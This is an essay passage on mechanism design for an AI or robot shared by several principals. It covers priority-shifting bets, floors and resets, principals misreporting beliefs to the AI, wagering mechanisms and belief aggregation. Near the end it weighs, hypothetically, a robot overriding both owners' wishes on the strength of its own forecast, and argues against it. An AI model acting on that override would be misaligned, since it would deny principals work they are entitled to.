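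$$\frac{\text{number of red cakes} + 1}{\text{number of green cakes} + 1}$$

After 600 red cakes and 400 green ones, the ratio is about 1.5. With the stubborn beliefs, it would be 1.5 to the power of 200, a number with 36 digits. If the colours are equally likely, the ratio settles at 1, and early luck has no lasting effect. Beker and Espino prove a general version of this result. If people disagree only about the probabilities, and each spreads their belief smoothly over a range that includes the truth, the ratio is certain to settle at a finite value, which depends on how much weight each originally gave to the true figure.

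But a finite ratio can still be large. If 80% of cakes are red, the ratio settles at 4, and Alice gets every cake from then on. She and Bob agree about the bakery by that time, but the AI continues to favor her because of their earlier disagreement.

Keeping an open mind can also reduce a predictor's weight. Suppose Alice is certain that the chance of a red cake is 60%, and is right, while Bob starts out considering every figure equally likely. After 600 red cakes and 400 green ones, Bob's estimate is almost perfect, but Alice's weight is about 26 times his because his early predictions were worse while he learned what she already assumed. The gap keeps growing, though slowly. This doesn't contradict Beker and Espino, since Alice has ruled out nearly everything that Bob thinks possible. Blume and Easley found that markets favour learners with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, as long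 as the truth is among the possibilities they consider.

Easley and colleagues show that someone who makes tiny random errors in weighing old beliefs against new data never settles on the truth, and loses everything to a rival who does. A shared AI could avoid this by doing the updating for its principals, but this wouldn't help a principal whose original beliefs ruled out the truth.

### Floors, caps and fresh starts

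An obvious remedy is to guarantee each principal a minimum share of the priority, but the minimum is hard to set when the robot can only halve a cake or give it whole to one person. Someone with less than a third of the priority gets nothing, so a minimum of 10% never directly gives Bob any cake. A minimum above a third makes the robot halve every cake, which eliminates the bet.

A low floor can still help someone who is behind recover sooner. Suppose the robot never counts a lead of more than five cakes, which keeps each person's share at about 12% or higher. If red and green are equally likely, someone who is five behind waits 20 cakes on average before getting another half. Without the floor, the average wait is infinite, because some losing runs last so long. Easley and colleagues propose a similar change to Bayesian learning for a different purpose. They keep the weight on each hypothesis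 from shrinking too far, so that the learner can recover quickly if the world changes.

Another remedy is to reset the weights to equal after every ten cakes. The table shows the long-run average value per cake under each of these arrangements, for stubborn beliefs of 60% and 40%.

| Arrangement | Worth to each by their own beliefs | Worth to each if the colours are equally likely | Worth to Bob if Alice is right |
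|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fresh start every ten cakes | 21.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| No lead above five counts | 27.2 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| No limit | nearly 30 | about 15 | almost 0 |

Each arrangement in the table looks better to Alice and Bob beforehand than the one above it, but is worse for Bob if he is wrong. The fresh start gives up more than four-fifths of the gain they expect from unlimited betting. The floor gives up less than a third, but it mostly protects Bob from endless waits and does much less for his average. The floor is the better compromise if the main concern is getting people to sign, and the fresh start is better if the loser depends on the cake.

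Designers could also cap the total weight a person can lose, which would stop the gap from growing indefinitely. For example, the robot could let the record on cakes affect decisions about cakes but never the repair of the roof. A cap on each bet would only slow the process. If every cake changed the ratio by a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.5, a lead of 32 would still make one person's weight 21 times the other's, and the gap could keep growing.

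Blume and colleagues find the same difference between two kinds of financial regulation. A tax on transactions makes people lose wealth more slowly, while a limit on borrowing caps how much they can lose. In their main simulation, there are two groups, and one group's income rises when the other's falls. One group knows that two outcomes are equally likely, and the other thinks one of them has a 55% chance. When they can bet freely, the mistaken group's average share of consumption falls from about 49% to 43% over 100 periods. Compared with an economy in which everyone knows the truth, the mistaken group's loss is equivalent to permanently consuming about 6% less.

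If these people can only save and borrow at a fixed return, they can't bet against each other, but they also insure their incomes less effectively. By the paper's pessimistic criterion, this restricted market does better than free trade when people's beliefs may lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, but worse when everyone's belief is within about one percentage point of the truth. The best borrowing limit in the example is 36% of an average year's income. People who agreed would borrow 33% to insure themselves, so the limit leaves room for insurance but very little for betting.

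The researchers describe these as illustrations from a small model. Total income in the model is fixed, so restrictions can't reduce what people produce. A cap on a shared AI, however, may prevent useful work that happens to benefit one side. Caps can also favour some people over others. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) find that prices and who gets what are affected when traders face different limits on what they can trade, and they examine how those differences change who survives.

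### Whether the losers would keep their word

A fresh start has to be part of the original policy. If Bob waits until he is losing to ask Alice to renegotiate, he has nothing to offer her. The rule keeps the policy Pareto-optimal at every stage, given their current beliefs, so any change that helps Bob hurts Alice. She will agree only out of kindness or because Bob can threaten to leave.

He may not want to leave, because he thinks he has just been unlucky. If he is 32 cakes behind and still believes that 60% of cakes are green, he expects to gain a fifth of a cake per day on Alice and draw level in 160 days. In the simulation by Blume and colleagues, the mistaken group still expects to prosper after 50 periods of decline. Losers who don't learn from the evidence may therefore honour the agreement longest, while those who do will realise sooner that they have no reason to stay.

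If Bob can leave, that limits the bet from the beginning. Suppose he could always get 12 a day from a robot of his own. Once his prospects under the shared policy fall below 12, he will leave, and Alice will lose whatever she gained from sharing. To keep him, the robot would have to leave him with at least 12 a day, even if the policy sets no such minimum. Alice can foresee this when she signs, so she will expect to win less, and some bargains that depended on large winnings will fail.

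Filan said that nobody sees really big revolts against institutions such as the stock market. Critch replied by pointing to Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement whose slogan was "We are the 99%", and asked what happens when 1% of people can afford the best predictions and use them to accumulate most of the resources. But protesting is a weaker threat than leaving, and the people in the movement couldn't take their share of the economy and start again elsewhere.

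The same may be true of a government that joins a shared AI and lets its own programme lapse. After ten years it may have no engineers, computers or usable fallback, so it will keep to the agreement however badly the bets have gone. Critch said he hoped people would not "lock the entire future into some technological equilibrium" that leaves huge numbers of people without a say. Such a government would need a floor, or a fallback that it keeps in working order, before the first bet is settled.

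## Why people may misreport their beliefs to the AI

A floor protects a principal whose beliefs turn out to be wrong. A principal can also seek protection earlier, by misreporting those beliefs to the AI. So far Alice and Bob have told the AI the truth, and one referee of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues thought principals would have good reason to. The AI favours whoever best predicts its observations, so each principal gains by supplying a model that fits reality, and in the referee's view this "eliminates the problem of cheating". Critch had been less optimistic a year earlier, ranking honest reporting as the second hardest of six problems that his result left open.

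### A small lie about the cake

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that the cake is red, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. Their starting weights are equal and fixed, and half a cake is again worth 20 and a whole cake is worth 30. The robot gives someone the whole cake when that person's priority weight is more than twice the other's.

| Alice reports | Weights if red (Alice to Bob) | Weights if green (Alice to Bob) | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
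|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, the truth | 6 to 1: all to Alice | 4 to 9: all to Bob | 18 | 27 |
| 50% | 5 to 1: all to Alice | 5 to 9: half each | 26 | 18 |

The lie gets Alice half of the cake if it is green and loses her nothing if it is red. Any report between 20% and 55% has the same effect, so she only has to understate her real belief by a little more than five percentage points.

Alice has an understandable motive for lying, because the honest policy is worth 18 to her and an even split would be worth 20. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that each principal does better than with an even split. A starting weight of 53% instead of 50% would also have got her half of a green cake without lying, so the false report here is a substitute for bargaining over the weights.

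People can also gain by lying when honest reports would lead to a good policy. If Alice is 90% sure of red, as in the original story, she expects 27 from reporting honestly. Reporting 50% instead raises her expectation to 29 and lowers Bob's from 27 to 18. Bob can do the same, but if both report 50%, the robot sees no disagreement and cuts the cake in half, and each gets 20.

### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

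The robot's three coarse options might seem to be the cause, so it helps to look at a good that the AI can divide in any proportion, with each person's utility equal to the logarithm of their share. Let *p* be the probability that Alice really gives to red, *q* the probability she reports, *r* the probability Bob reports, and *w* Alice's starting weight. Her shares are

$$s_{\text{red}} = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-w)r} \qquad s_{\text{green}} = \frac{w(1-q)}{w(1-q) + (1-w)(1-r)}$$

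and her expected utility is $p \ln s_{\text{red}} + (1-p)\ln s_{\text{green}}$. If she raises her report slightly, this changes at the rate

$$\frac{p\,(1-s_{\text{red}})}{q} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s_{\text{green}})}{1-q}$$

When Alice reports honestly, *q* equals *p* and the expression becomes $s_{\text{green}} - s_{\text{red}}$. If she thinks red is more likely than Bob says, her share is larger when the cake is red, so the expression is negative and she gains by lowering her report. If she thinks red is less likely than he says, she gains by raising it. Unless they agree, she therefore gains by moving her report towards Bob's. To know which way to lie, she only needs to know whether Bob's figure is higher or lower than hers.

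The referee would have been right if Alice wanted priority weight for its own sake. Without the factors $(1-s_{\text{red}})$ and $(1-s_{\text{green}})$, the expression would be zero exactly when *q* equals *p*, so honesty maximises the expected logarithm of her weight relative to Bob's. But Alice wants cake, and extra weight gets her less cake when she already has most of the cake. If she moves her report towards Bob's, she gives up some weight when her colour comes up and gains some when it doesn't, which is when extra weight gets her more cake.

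If *w* is tiny, her share is small whatever the colour, so both factors are close to 1 and honesty is close to her best choice. The table shows an example in which Alice is 90% sure of red and everyone else reports 10%. It expresses the policy's value to her as the fixed share she would find equally good.

| Alice's starting weight | Her most profitable report | Value if she is honest | Value with that report |
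|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| 90% | 52.1% | 92.3% | 96.3% |

With equal weights, Alice's lie lowers the policy's value to Bob from 72.2% to 60.2%. If both lie, each allowing for the other's lie, they report 75% and 25% instead of 90% and 10%, and the policy is worth 67.2% to each of them. Both would do better if neither lied, but each would do even better as the only liar.

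The AI could try to infer people's beliefs from their actions instead of asking. Critch expects it will have to learn both beliefs and utilities in some such way. He mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a human and a robot both aim at what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach the robot well. Two people who compete for one robot's help have less reason to teach it well. If Alice knows the robot is watching, she can act less sure of red than she is.

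### Predictions that nobody tests

Even a perfect reward for accuracy would apply only to beliefs about things the AI observes. Critch notes that principals may also distort their beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions will affect them. Suppose the robot has one free afternoon and can either mend Alice's old pipe or put up Bob's shelf. A flood would lower Alice's utility by 20, and she thinks the pipe has a 10% chance of bursting if nobody mends it, so the repair is worth 2 to her. The shelf is worth 6 to Bob. If the robot gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it should put up the shelf.

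If Alice reports a 90% chance of a flood unless the pipe is mended, the repair appears to be worth 18, and the robot mends the pipe. She and Bob both predicted that a mended pipe wouldn't flood, and it doesn't. Her priority weight doesn't fall, because the rule scores only predictions about what the AI sees given the actions it took, not claims about what would have happened otherwise. Principals can therefore exaggerate most safely about the dangers they most want the AI to prevent.

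### Betting systems that reward honesty

Other betting rules do make honesty pay. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, describe one in which each player stakes some money and states a probability for an event. Let $m_i$ be player *i*'s stake, $q_i$ the stated probability, and *x* a number that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The player's net gain is

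$$m_i\,(S_i - \bar{S}), \qquad S_i = 1 - (x - q_i)^2$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average of everyone's scores, weighted by their stakes. The gains and losses add up to zero, so nobody outside the group has to pay. Alice's report affects only her own score, and she gets the highest expected score by stating the probability she believes.

Suppose Alice and Bob each stake $10, and Alice reports a 60% chance that the cake is red while Bob reports 10%. Alice gains $3.25 if the cake is red and loses $1.75 if it is green. If she really believes 60%, she expects to gain $1.25, whereas reporting 50% would lower that to $1.20. The referee's remark applies well to this system but not to the AI's rule.

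The drawback is that the bets are small. If Alice reports 90% and Bob 10%, the loser pays only $4, though both would happily bet the other $6. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, point out that such systems leave people with a lot of money they would still like to bet against each other, which means the systems aren't Pareto-optimal.

Unused money can also bring back the motive to lie, because the system rewards honesty about beliefs only as long as people can't lie about their budgets. *Eliciting and Aggregating Information for Better Decision Making* (Freeman, 2018) gives an example with four people who have a dollar each and put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The most any of them can lose is 36 cents. The person at 70% can therefore claim to have $2.04 without risking more than her real dollar, which raises her expected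 gain from 17 cents to 26. If she also lowers her stated probability to 60%, her possible losses shrink, so she can safely claim to have $2.78 and expect to gain 30 cents.

### Four properties that cannot go together

Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan proved that no betting system can have all of these properties:

- **Honesty:** nobody can raise their expected gain by misreporting their belief, whatever the others report.
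- **Voluntary participation:** nobody has to expect a loss from taking part.
- **No outside subsidy:** the organiser never pays out more than it takes in.
- **Pareto optimality:** going by what people report, no further bet within their budgets would benefit someone and harm nobody.

As Freeman states the theorem, it holds for any number of people, even if they all stake the same amount. Pareto optimality requires nearly everyone to bet their whole budget. Two people who disagree must then bet at odds between their beliefs, and at least one of them can get better odds by reporting a belief closer to the other's, as Alice does with the cake.

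Any three of the properties are compatible:

| Property given up | A system with the other three |
|---|---|
| Honesty | A betting pool that puts each person's money on the side they favour at the final odds |
| Pareto optimality | The scoring system of Lambert and colleagues |
| Voluntary participation | Take everyone's stake, whatever they report |
| No outside subsidy | Sell unlimited bets at fixed odds |

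Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan gave up some Pareto optimality. Their double clinching auction sells bets for and against an event in two auctions with rising prices, and limits the number of bets so the organiser can't lose money. In simulations with forecasts from a real contest, it came much closer to Pareto optimality than earlier systems that also reward honest reporting.

In *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, Freeman and Pennock tested how much bettors could gain by lying under a mechanism that doesn't guarantee honesty is the best strategy. They took forecasts of 1,643 American football matches, with between 64 and 1,574 forecasters per match, and added imaginary stakes. When the stakes were as unequal as real wealth, only 55 of the 82,150 bettors they checked could gain by lying. These 55 had staked about 119 times the average, and lying earned them 1–2%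 of their stake. About 10% of bettors could gain in groups of ten, and less than 2% in groups of 50. These figures assume that a liar knows exactly what everyone else has reported, so real opportunities would be rarer.

That is reassuring for an AI with a million users of similar weight, but much less so for a couple's robot or an AI shared by two governments, where each principal has a large effect on the outcome.

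### Whether lotteries are a way out

The impossibility result covers systems whose payouts depend only on the reports, the stakes and the event. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) show in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* that a system can meet all four conditions if it also uses lotteries. One of their designs starts with a scoring system that rewards honest reports, but gives people lottery tickets in proportion to their payouts instead of paying them directly. One ticket then wins the whole pool. The lottery doesn't change anyone's expected payout, so people still do best on average by reporting honestly. Anyone could lose their whole stake, so nobody has money they could safely promise to a side bet.

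This uses the term "Pareto optimal" loosely, as the cake example shows. If Alice and Bob each stake $10 and put the chance that the cake is red at 90% and 10%, a red cake would give Alice a 70% chance of winning the $20 pool and Bob a 30% chance. By their own beliefs, each expects to receive $13.20. Each would expect $18 if the whole pool went to whoever was right about the colour, so both would prefer that to the lottery, even though Chen and colleagues have ruled out a certain kind of extra bet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the payouts vary a great deal and that everyone except the winner loses money. This makes the lottery even less appealing to people who dislike risk.

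### Honest rules for choosing a plan

Shared AIs mostly hand out help rather than money, so the result about wagers is only a parallel. *Strategy-proof choice of acts* (Sprumont, 2016) is closer, because it studies rules that choose a plan for a group based on the beliefs and wishes its members report. Suppose there are two people, neither can ever gain by lying, and, once the facts are known, no other outcome would have been better for one and at least as good for the other. Then, in every situation, the plan must give one of them their favourite outcome. *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* studies a weaker efficiency condition, under which the rule only has to choose the plan everybody likes best when there is one.

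Half a cake is nobody's favourite outcome, so a rule that met Sprumont's conditions would never split the cake. But his result covers rules that must work for every possible combination of beliefs and wishes. If the robot already knows how much its owners value cake, it has more options. It could offer them a fixed choice between the wager and an even split, and carry out the wager only if both say yes. Alice should say yes if she thinks the chance of red is above two-thirds, and no if she thinks it is lower. She can't gain by lying, because her answer can only decide between those two plans.

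This simple vote keeps the answers honest and the bet voluntary, but it misses some gains. If Alice thinks there is a 60% chance the cake is red and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance, she votes no and they get 20 each. Both would have preferred a plan that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and, if it is green, tosses a coin to decide whether Bob gets it all or they split it equally. Under that plan, Alice expects 22 and Bob expects 22.5. The robot can't search for such a plan without asking how confident they are, and once their answers determine the terms, they have a reason to misreport their confidence.

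### Hiding evidence

Most work on honest betting assumes that people's beliefs are fixed, so that Alice wouldn't change her mind if she heard what Bob thinks. If beliefs can change, Alice has another reason to mislead. Suppose she has seen the baker's order and knows that the cake is red, while Bob is still 90% sure it is green. If she says nothing, she gets the whole cake. If she shows him the order, they no longer disagree, and the robot cuts the cake in half. Staying silent leaves her 10 better off and Bob 20 worse off than if she had shown him the order.

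Bob can't get Alice to reveal the evidence by offering her a share of this cake, because if he keeps any of it, she gets less than the 30 she can get by staying quiet. He would have to offer her something else.

A report of 100% might make Bob suspicious if he sees it before he signs. Alice can avoid this by reporting 50%, which makes her appear to have no opinion. She will still get the whole cake if it is red. Her false report therefore both hides evidence and improves her terms.

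Lambert and colleagues note a similar problem in prediction markets, where people trade over time on the outcome of an event. Traders may hold back what they know, or try to spread false beliefs and profit from them later. An AI that let its principals revise their reports over time could have the same problem. In Lambert and colleagues' own system, everyone reports at once. They find that if people share a prior and learn from each other's stakes, they would misreport only slightly, and this misreporting disappears as each person's share of the money shrinks.

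### Making a prediction come true

Principals can also influence what the AI observes. The robot acts on the colour it perceives, so Alice can benefit without changing the cake itself. If the cake is green, a red bulb in the kitchen could make it look red and raise her payoff from 0 to 30.

In *A Mechanism‐Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2007) study two people who have different, private beliefs and bet on what one of them will do. That person can change the result of the bet, but at a cost. Eliaz and Spiegler ask when the bettors can still obtain the gains they expect from betting. This is easier the more similar the cost of manipulation is across the possible situations. If the costs are exactly equal, some arrangement works whatever distribution the bettors' beliefs come from. In *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009), two people bet on the outcome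 of a game they are about to play. Principals are in much the same position whenever their AI observes their behaviour, as a household robot does all day.

The rule for shifting priorities is very vulnerable to manipulation because it counts every observation. Suppose Alice privately tosses a coin ten times and includes the results in her sealed report as a prediction of what she will say to the robot on Monday morning. Bob reasonably gives each word an even chance of being "heads" or "tails". On Monday Alice reads out her list. Each word doubles her weight relative to Bob's, multiplying it by 1,024 after all ten, even though she has only predicted her own words.

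Her report is truthful, so a system that guarantees honest reports would not stop her. Bob could protect himself if he saw her prediction before giving his own, because he would then expect the same words. A designer could also exclude observations that a principal controls, or keep each bet too small to make tampering with its result worthwhile. Neither is easy for an AI whose work is largely watching and listening to the people it serves.

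### Exaggerating the fallback

In Critch's main example of dishonesty, Alice may overstate what she could get on her own so that Bob offers her a higher starting weight to keep her in the deal.

Suppose their beliefs are again 90% and 10%, and each could really get 15 alone. The wager is worth 27 to each. Alice now claims that she could get 28 elsewhere. The robot could satisfy her by giving her every red cake and tossing a coin over a green one, as in the plan above. With these beliefs, that plan is worth 28 to her and 22.5 to Bob, who accepts because 22.5 is better than 15. But if Bob also claims to have an offer worth 28, no plan can satisfy both of them, and they end up with 15 each even though both would have gained from sharing a robot.

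Economists know this problem from ordinary sales. *SBBA* (2016), a paper on auctions, describes a seller with one item and a potential buyer, each of whom privately knows what the item is worth to them. If the price would be lower than the most the buyer would pay, the seller gains by overstating the item's worth. The buyer has the opposite incentive, to understate it. No system can get honest reports, keep participation voluntary, balance its budget, and complete the sale exactly when both sides would benefit. This is true even if everyone knows how likely each valuation is and the system can use lotteries. The problem doesn't depend on any disagreement about facts, so an AI that avoided bets would still have to deal with principals who bluff about their alternatives.

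### What the no-betting test still has to take on trust

False reports about beliefs can't affect the shared-belief condition of the no-betting test. The test also requires that each person prefer the deal given their own beliefs, but the AI can check this with a yes-or-no question, without asking for probabilities.

A single false number about someone's utility can be enough to get a bet approved. If half a cake is worth 20 to both Alice and Bob, the bet fails. Suppose Alice claims that half a cake is worth only 9 to her, perhaps saying that she is giving a party. She would then prefer the bet at any shared chance of red above 30%, and Bob would prefer it at any chance below a third. The bet passes because a shared belief of 32% would justify it.

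When Alice misreports her utility to get past the no-betting test, Bob has no reason to expose her, because he wants the wager too and they both expect to gain from it. The AI may be the only party that needs the truth. Bob does have good reason to object if Alice misreports her belief to the AI that settles bets, because she does so at his expense.

Gilboa and colleagues think that utilities will be observable in many cases, for instance if retirement funds have to publish and justify their trades. Households don't have to do this, but Alice's lie can still hurt her if the robot uses the same number for its other decisions. After her claim, a robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights would score an even split at 14.5 and giving the whole cake to either of them at 15. It would stop cutting their cakes in half, and Alice would lose the certain 20, which she really prefers to a coin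 toss.

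## What an AI that refuses to bet would do instead

An AI that refuses to settle bets still needs beliefs to act on. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot has to buy candles to match a cake that nobody has seen. Alice expects the cake to be red and Bob expects it to be green, so the robot can't act on a shared belief. It could average their opinions, make its own forecast, have them compare evidence, or ask them what to do.

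### Averaging the principals' beliefs

Averaging Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% gives a 50% chance of red. If the robot adopts that figure and keeps a fixed, equal weight on each person's utility, it cuts the cake in half, because the even split is worth 20 to each of them and the wager only 15. It would do the same under any belief, since the split always beats the wager when the weights are equal. The average does matter for the candles, because at 50% the robot has no reason to prefer either colour and any small clue would decide the choice.

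A robot that works this way will sometimes turn down plans that both of its owners want, and a cleverer way of combining their beliefs wouldn't prevent this. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that decides as one rational person would, with a single set of beliefs and a single set of values. The group's beliefs may depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The group must hold any belief that all its members share, and its decisions must be Pareto-optimal. They proved that such a group has to take all its beliefs from a single member.

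Suppose the robot thinks the cake is equally likely to be green or red, and someone proposes a plan that would raise Bob's utility by 1 if it is green and lower it by 2 if it is red. Bob is 90% sure of green, so he expects to gain 0.7. The plan also gives Alice 0.1 whatever the colour, so both want it. But by the robot's estimate, Bob would lose 0.5 on average, which outweighs Alice's 0.1, so the robot refuses.

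The same problem would arise if the robot held a different estimate, because no single estimate can match both Alice's and Bob's. Someone could design a gamble that looks good to a person the robot disagrees with and bad to the robot, then add a small benefit for the other person so that both want it. The robot can avoid this only by giving no weight to the wishes of anyone whose beliefs it doesn't share.

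Alice gains whether or not Bob's gamble pays off, so he isn't betting against her. His gamble would even pass the no-betting test, because both would expect to gain if they thought green was more than two-thirds likely. So an AI that acts on a pooled belief stops people from taking risks that fall only on themselves, as well as from betting against each other.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found much the same within Savage's theory, even for a single group whose beliefs and wishes are fixed in advance. Under mild versions of the unanimity requirement, one member must be a dictator. A stronger version requires the group to favour any plan that one member prefers and nobody dislikes. Even a dictatorship can fail this requirement, because Alice, as dictator, may be indifferent to something Bob wants. Mongin's exceptions include groups whose members all share the same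 beliefs or all share the same utilities. The bet-settling rule avoids these results because it never forms a single belief.

In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues got around them differently, by requiring the group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members agree on all the probabilities involved. Suppose everybody gives some event a chance of exactly one half. Then nobody cares whether a prize depends on the event happening or not happening. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also put the chance at one half. From this requirement, Gilboa and colleagues show that the group's probability for every event has to be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utility a weighted sum of theirs. Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour, so the robot doesn't have to arrange the wager they both want and may cut the cake in half.

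The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's beliefs and wishes get, so a robot that took all of its beliefs from Alice and all of its wishes from Bob would satisfy it. Gilboa and colleagues still found the result encouraging, because if fair pooling were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from representing anyone but its own voters.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa imagined consulting several experts about both the odds and the value of the outcomes. All the experts may prefer one option while their averaged odds and averaged values favour another, and Raiffa thought the decision should follow the averages. That seems right for experts, who only give advice, but Alice and Bob own the robot and have to live with what it does, so they have a better claim to get what they both asked for.

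### What happens to an average when evidence arrives

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that averaging people's probabilities fits badly with learning. Suppose a bakery makes either 80% red cakes or 80% green ones. Alice is 90% sure that it makes mostly red cakes, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance of that, and the first cake is red.

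| Chance that the bakery is mostly red | Alice | Bob | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cake | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| After one red cake | 97% | 31% | 64% |

A robot that averaged their opinions at the start and then updated the resulting 50% would reach 80% instead of 64%. Alice had given a red cake a 74% chance and Bob had given it 26%, so updating the average by Bayes' rule amounts to giving her opinion 74% of the weight from then on and his 26%.

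Bet-settling would shift the principals' priority weights by exactly these factors. Here they change only whose forecasts the robot relies on, and what each principal wants still counts equally. An AI can therefore learn from a principal's good forecasting record without giving that principal more of the cake.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) removes the conflict between the two figures by averaging beliefs geometrically. For two people with equal weight, the average is the square root of the product of their odds. Alice's 9 to 1 and Bob's 1 to 9 average to even odds at the start. After the red cake, her 36 to 1 and his 4 to 9 average to 4 to 1, or 80%. The robot gets the same figure by updating the even odds. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity, adding up values and averaging beliefs geometrically is the only method that keeps a group rational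 as evidence comes in.

Geometric averaging is fragile when one principal is certain. In the grid experiment by Desai and colleagues, one principal gave a slip no chance and the other gave it a 20% chance. The geometric average is zero, so the AI would be certain that it couldn't slip. An ordinary average would be 10%.

Averaging also encourages Alice to exaggerate her disagreement with Bob, whereas bet-settling encourages her to understate it. Suppose she believes that red is 60% likely and Bob reports 10%. If she reports honestly, the average is 35%, and the robot buys green candles. If she reports 100%, the average rises to 55%, and it buys red ones. The kind of planner Mudekereza describes gives more weight to people who consider a narrower range of beliefs plausible, which would give them even more reason to sound sure.

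Pivato and Tchouante have a more basic objection. They see no reason to use the same theorem to decide what to believe, which is a question about evidence, and how to weigh people's welfare, which is an ethical question. They give each question its own condition. The one for beliefs applies only to plans with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. It still keeps the group's probability within the range of its members' probabilities, which would be a mistake if the AI knew more than they did. For example, if the robot had seen the baker's order for a green cake, it should put the chance of red well below Bob's 10%.

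### Using the AI's own forecast

The regulator in the economists' models knows nothing about the odds beyond what the traders believe. Gilboa and colleagues admit that their no-betting test is irrelevant when someone can compute the probabilities or estimate them scientifically. They had in mind markets and wars, where they thought nobody could do this.

An AI may know more than such a regulator. It can read far more published material than a household or company could, and an assistant that also reads everybody's messages may know private facts that some of its principals don't. Its principals can test its forecasts by recording them and comparing them with what happens, as the forecasting website Metaculus does in contests for people and AI systems. But a good record on public events wouldn't show how well the AI would judge a household dispute, where the answer may depend on facts that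 only one person knows.

A forecast doesn't change how a robot with equal weights divides the cake, but it shows who would lose the wager. If the robot puts the chance of red at 95%, the wager is worth 28.5 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob. If it then carries out the wager without telling Bob its forecast, it takes away his half of the cake because of a mistake of his that it could have corrected in a sentence. If two friends bet on Michael Jackson's birth year and a third friend, who holds the money, knows the year, they would expect him to tell them before the bet.

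The robot works for both Alice and Bob, so Alice's share in it entitles her to its help but not to its silence towards Bob. If it worked only for her, she could reasonably object to it spoiling her bargain, on the grounds that she formed her opinion honestly and Bob chose to bet. The robot should state its forecast, and how reliable its forecasts have been, before every wager, because it could favour one side if it chose when to speak up. This rule also means that nobody has to decide how sure the robot must be before it owes Bob a warning.

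Acting on the forecast against the wishes of both principals, however, risks harming both of them. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, Bob thinks 20%, and both want the robot to paint the fence. The robot's forecast is 90%. If the forecast is right, refusing to paint saves them a ruined coat of paint. If it is wrong, or if they have an awning the robot doesn't know about, they lose a day's work that they had every right to ask for. An error in a widely used system would also affect every household that relies on it, all at once.

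So overriding both principals does more harm than quietly settling their bet if the AI is mistaken, and less if it is right. It seldom has to do either. It can tell Alice and Bob that it expects rain, and if they still want the fence painted, it can paint it, since the paint is theirs. Refusing a wager is also a much smaller intrusion than refusing to paint, because each of them still gets half a cake and can bet with something else.

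### Comparing evidence first

Critch told Filan that he would like to see mechanisms for sharing information among the people and institutions that govern a powerful AI, so that they all start from the same facts. An institution that knew more at first might get a small benefit for it. He thought an AI should try not to disturb people's preferences, but that people can change each other's beliefs by sharing information.

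Sharing evidence can do better than averaging opinions. If the two people in Aumann's coin example each privately see a different toss land heads, each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the average is also 2/3. But the two tosses together put the chance at 3/4. If they had both watched the same toss, 2/3 would be correct. An AI that collects only their probabilities can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask them what they saw.

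The wager can fall through even if Alice and Bob still disagree. Alice's odds on red are 9 to 1, and she would be indifferent to the wager if they fell to 2 to 1. If they see evidence that both consider more than 4.5 times as likely with a green cake as with a red one, she will withdraw, even though the same evidence makes Bob keener. Equally strong evidence for red would make Bob withdraw. Both could still accept gentler bets, in which the loser gets some cake.

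The AI has to be careful about timing, because evidence can also ruin useful deals. Cai and Djal, whose money depends on the price of oil, gain from insuring each other while the price is uncertain. Once everyone has seen proof that oil will be expensive, Cai will keep the $2 and Djal will have only 10 cents. They would need to sign the insurance before anyone, including the AI, looks at the evidence.

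Sharing will fail if somebody profits from keeping quiet, as Alice does when only she has seen the baker's order. An AI can remove a smaller obstacle, the need for one side to go first, by holding each side's evidence until both have handed theirs over.

Some disagreements would remain even after a complete exchange of information, because people differ in upbringing and have experience they can't convey. Critch and Russell say that their theorem requires only a "persistent disagreement" that the AI can't mediate. The principals may also disagree about the AI itself. Suppose the robot announces a 95% chance of red. Bob will drop the wager if this raises his own estimate above a third, but he may stay at 10% if he thinks the robot's camera is faulty.

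Filan suggested that even people's starting points can change, for example when they learn a new rule of inference, and he hoped that people from different cultures could reason their way closer together. That may take years, which is too slow to settle a disagreement about a cake that arrives tomorrow.

A bet on the remaining disagreement is much less objectionable than the one in Critch's recording example, because neither person is exploiting a fact the other lacks. But Mongin's objection still applies, because their beliefs still contradict each other.

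### Asking before betting

An AI could ignore disputed facts when it divides its help and make an exception only for a bet that its principals have explicitly accepted. Critch and Russell thought that making the bets in a contract more explicit might make the contract more attractive to both sides. For the cake, the robot could put the following offer to Alice and Bob:

- If the cake is red, Alice gets all of it. If it is green, Bob does.
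- Alice puts the chance of red at 90%, and Bob puts it at 10%.
- The robot's forecast is 60%, which makes the wager worth 18 to Alice and 12 to Bob.
- If either of them says no or doesn't answer, each gets half, which is worth 20.

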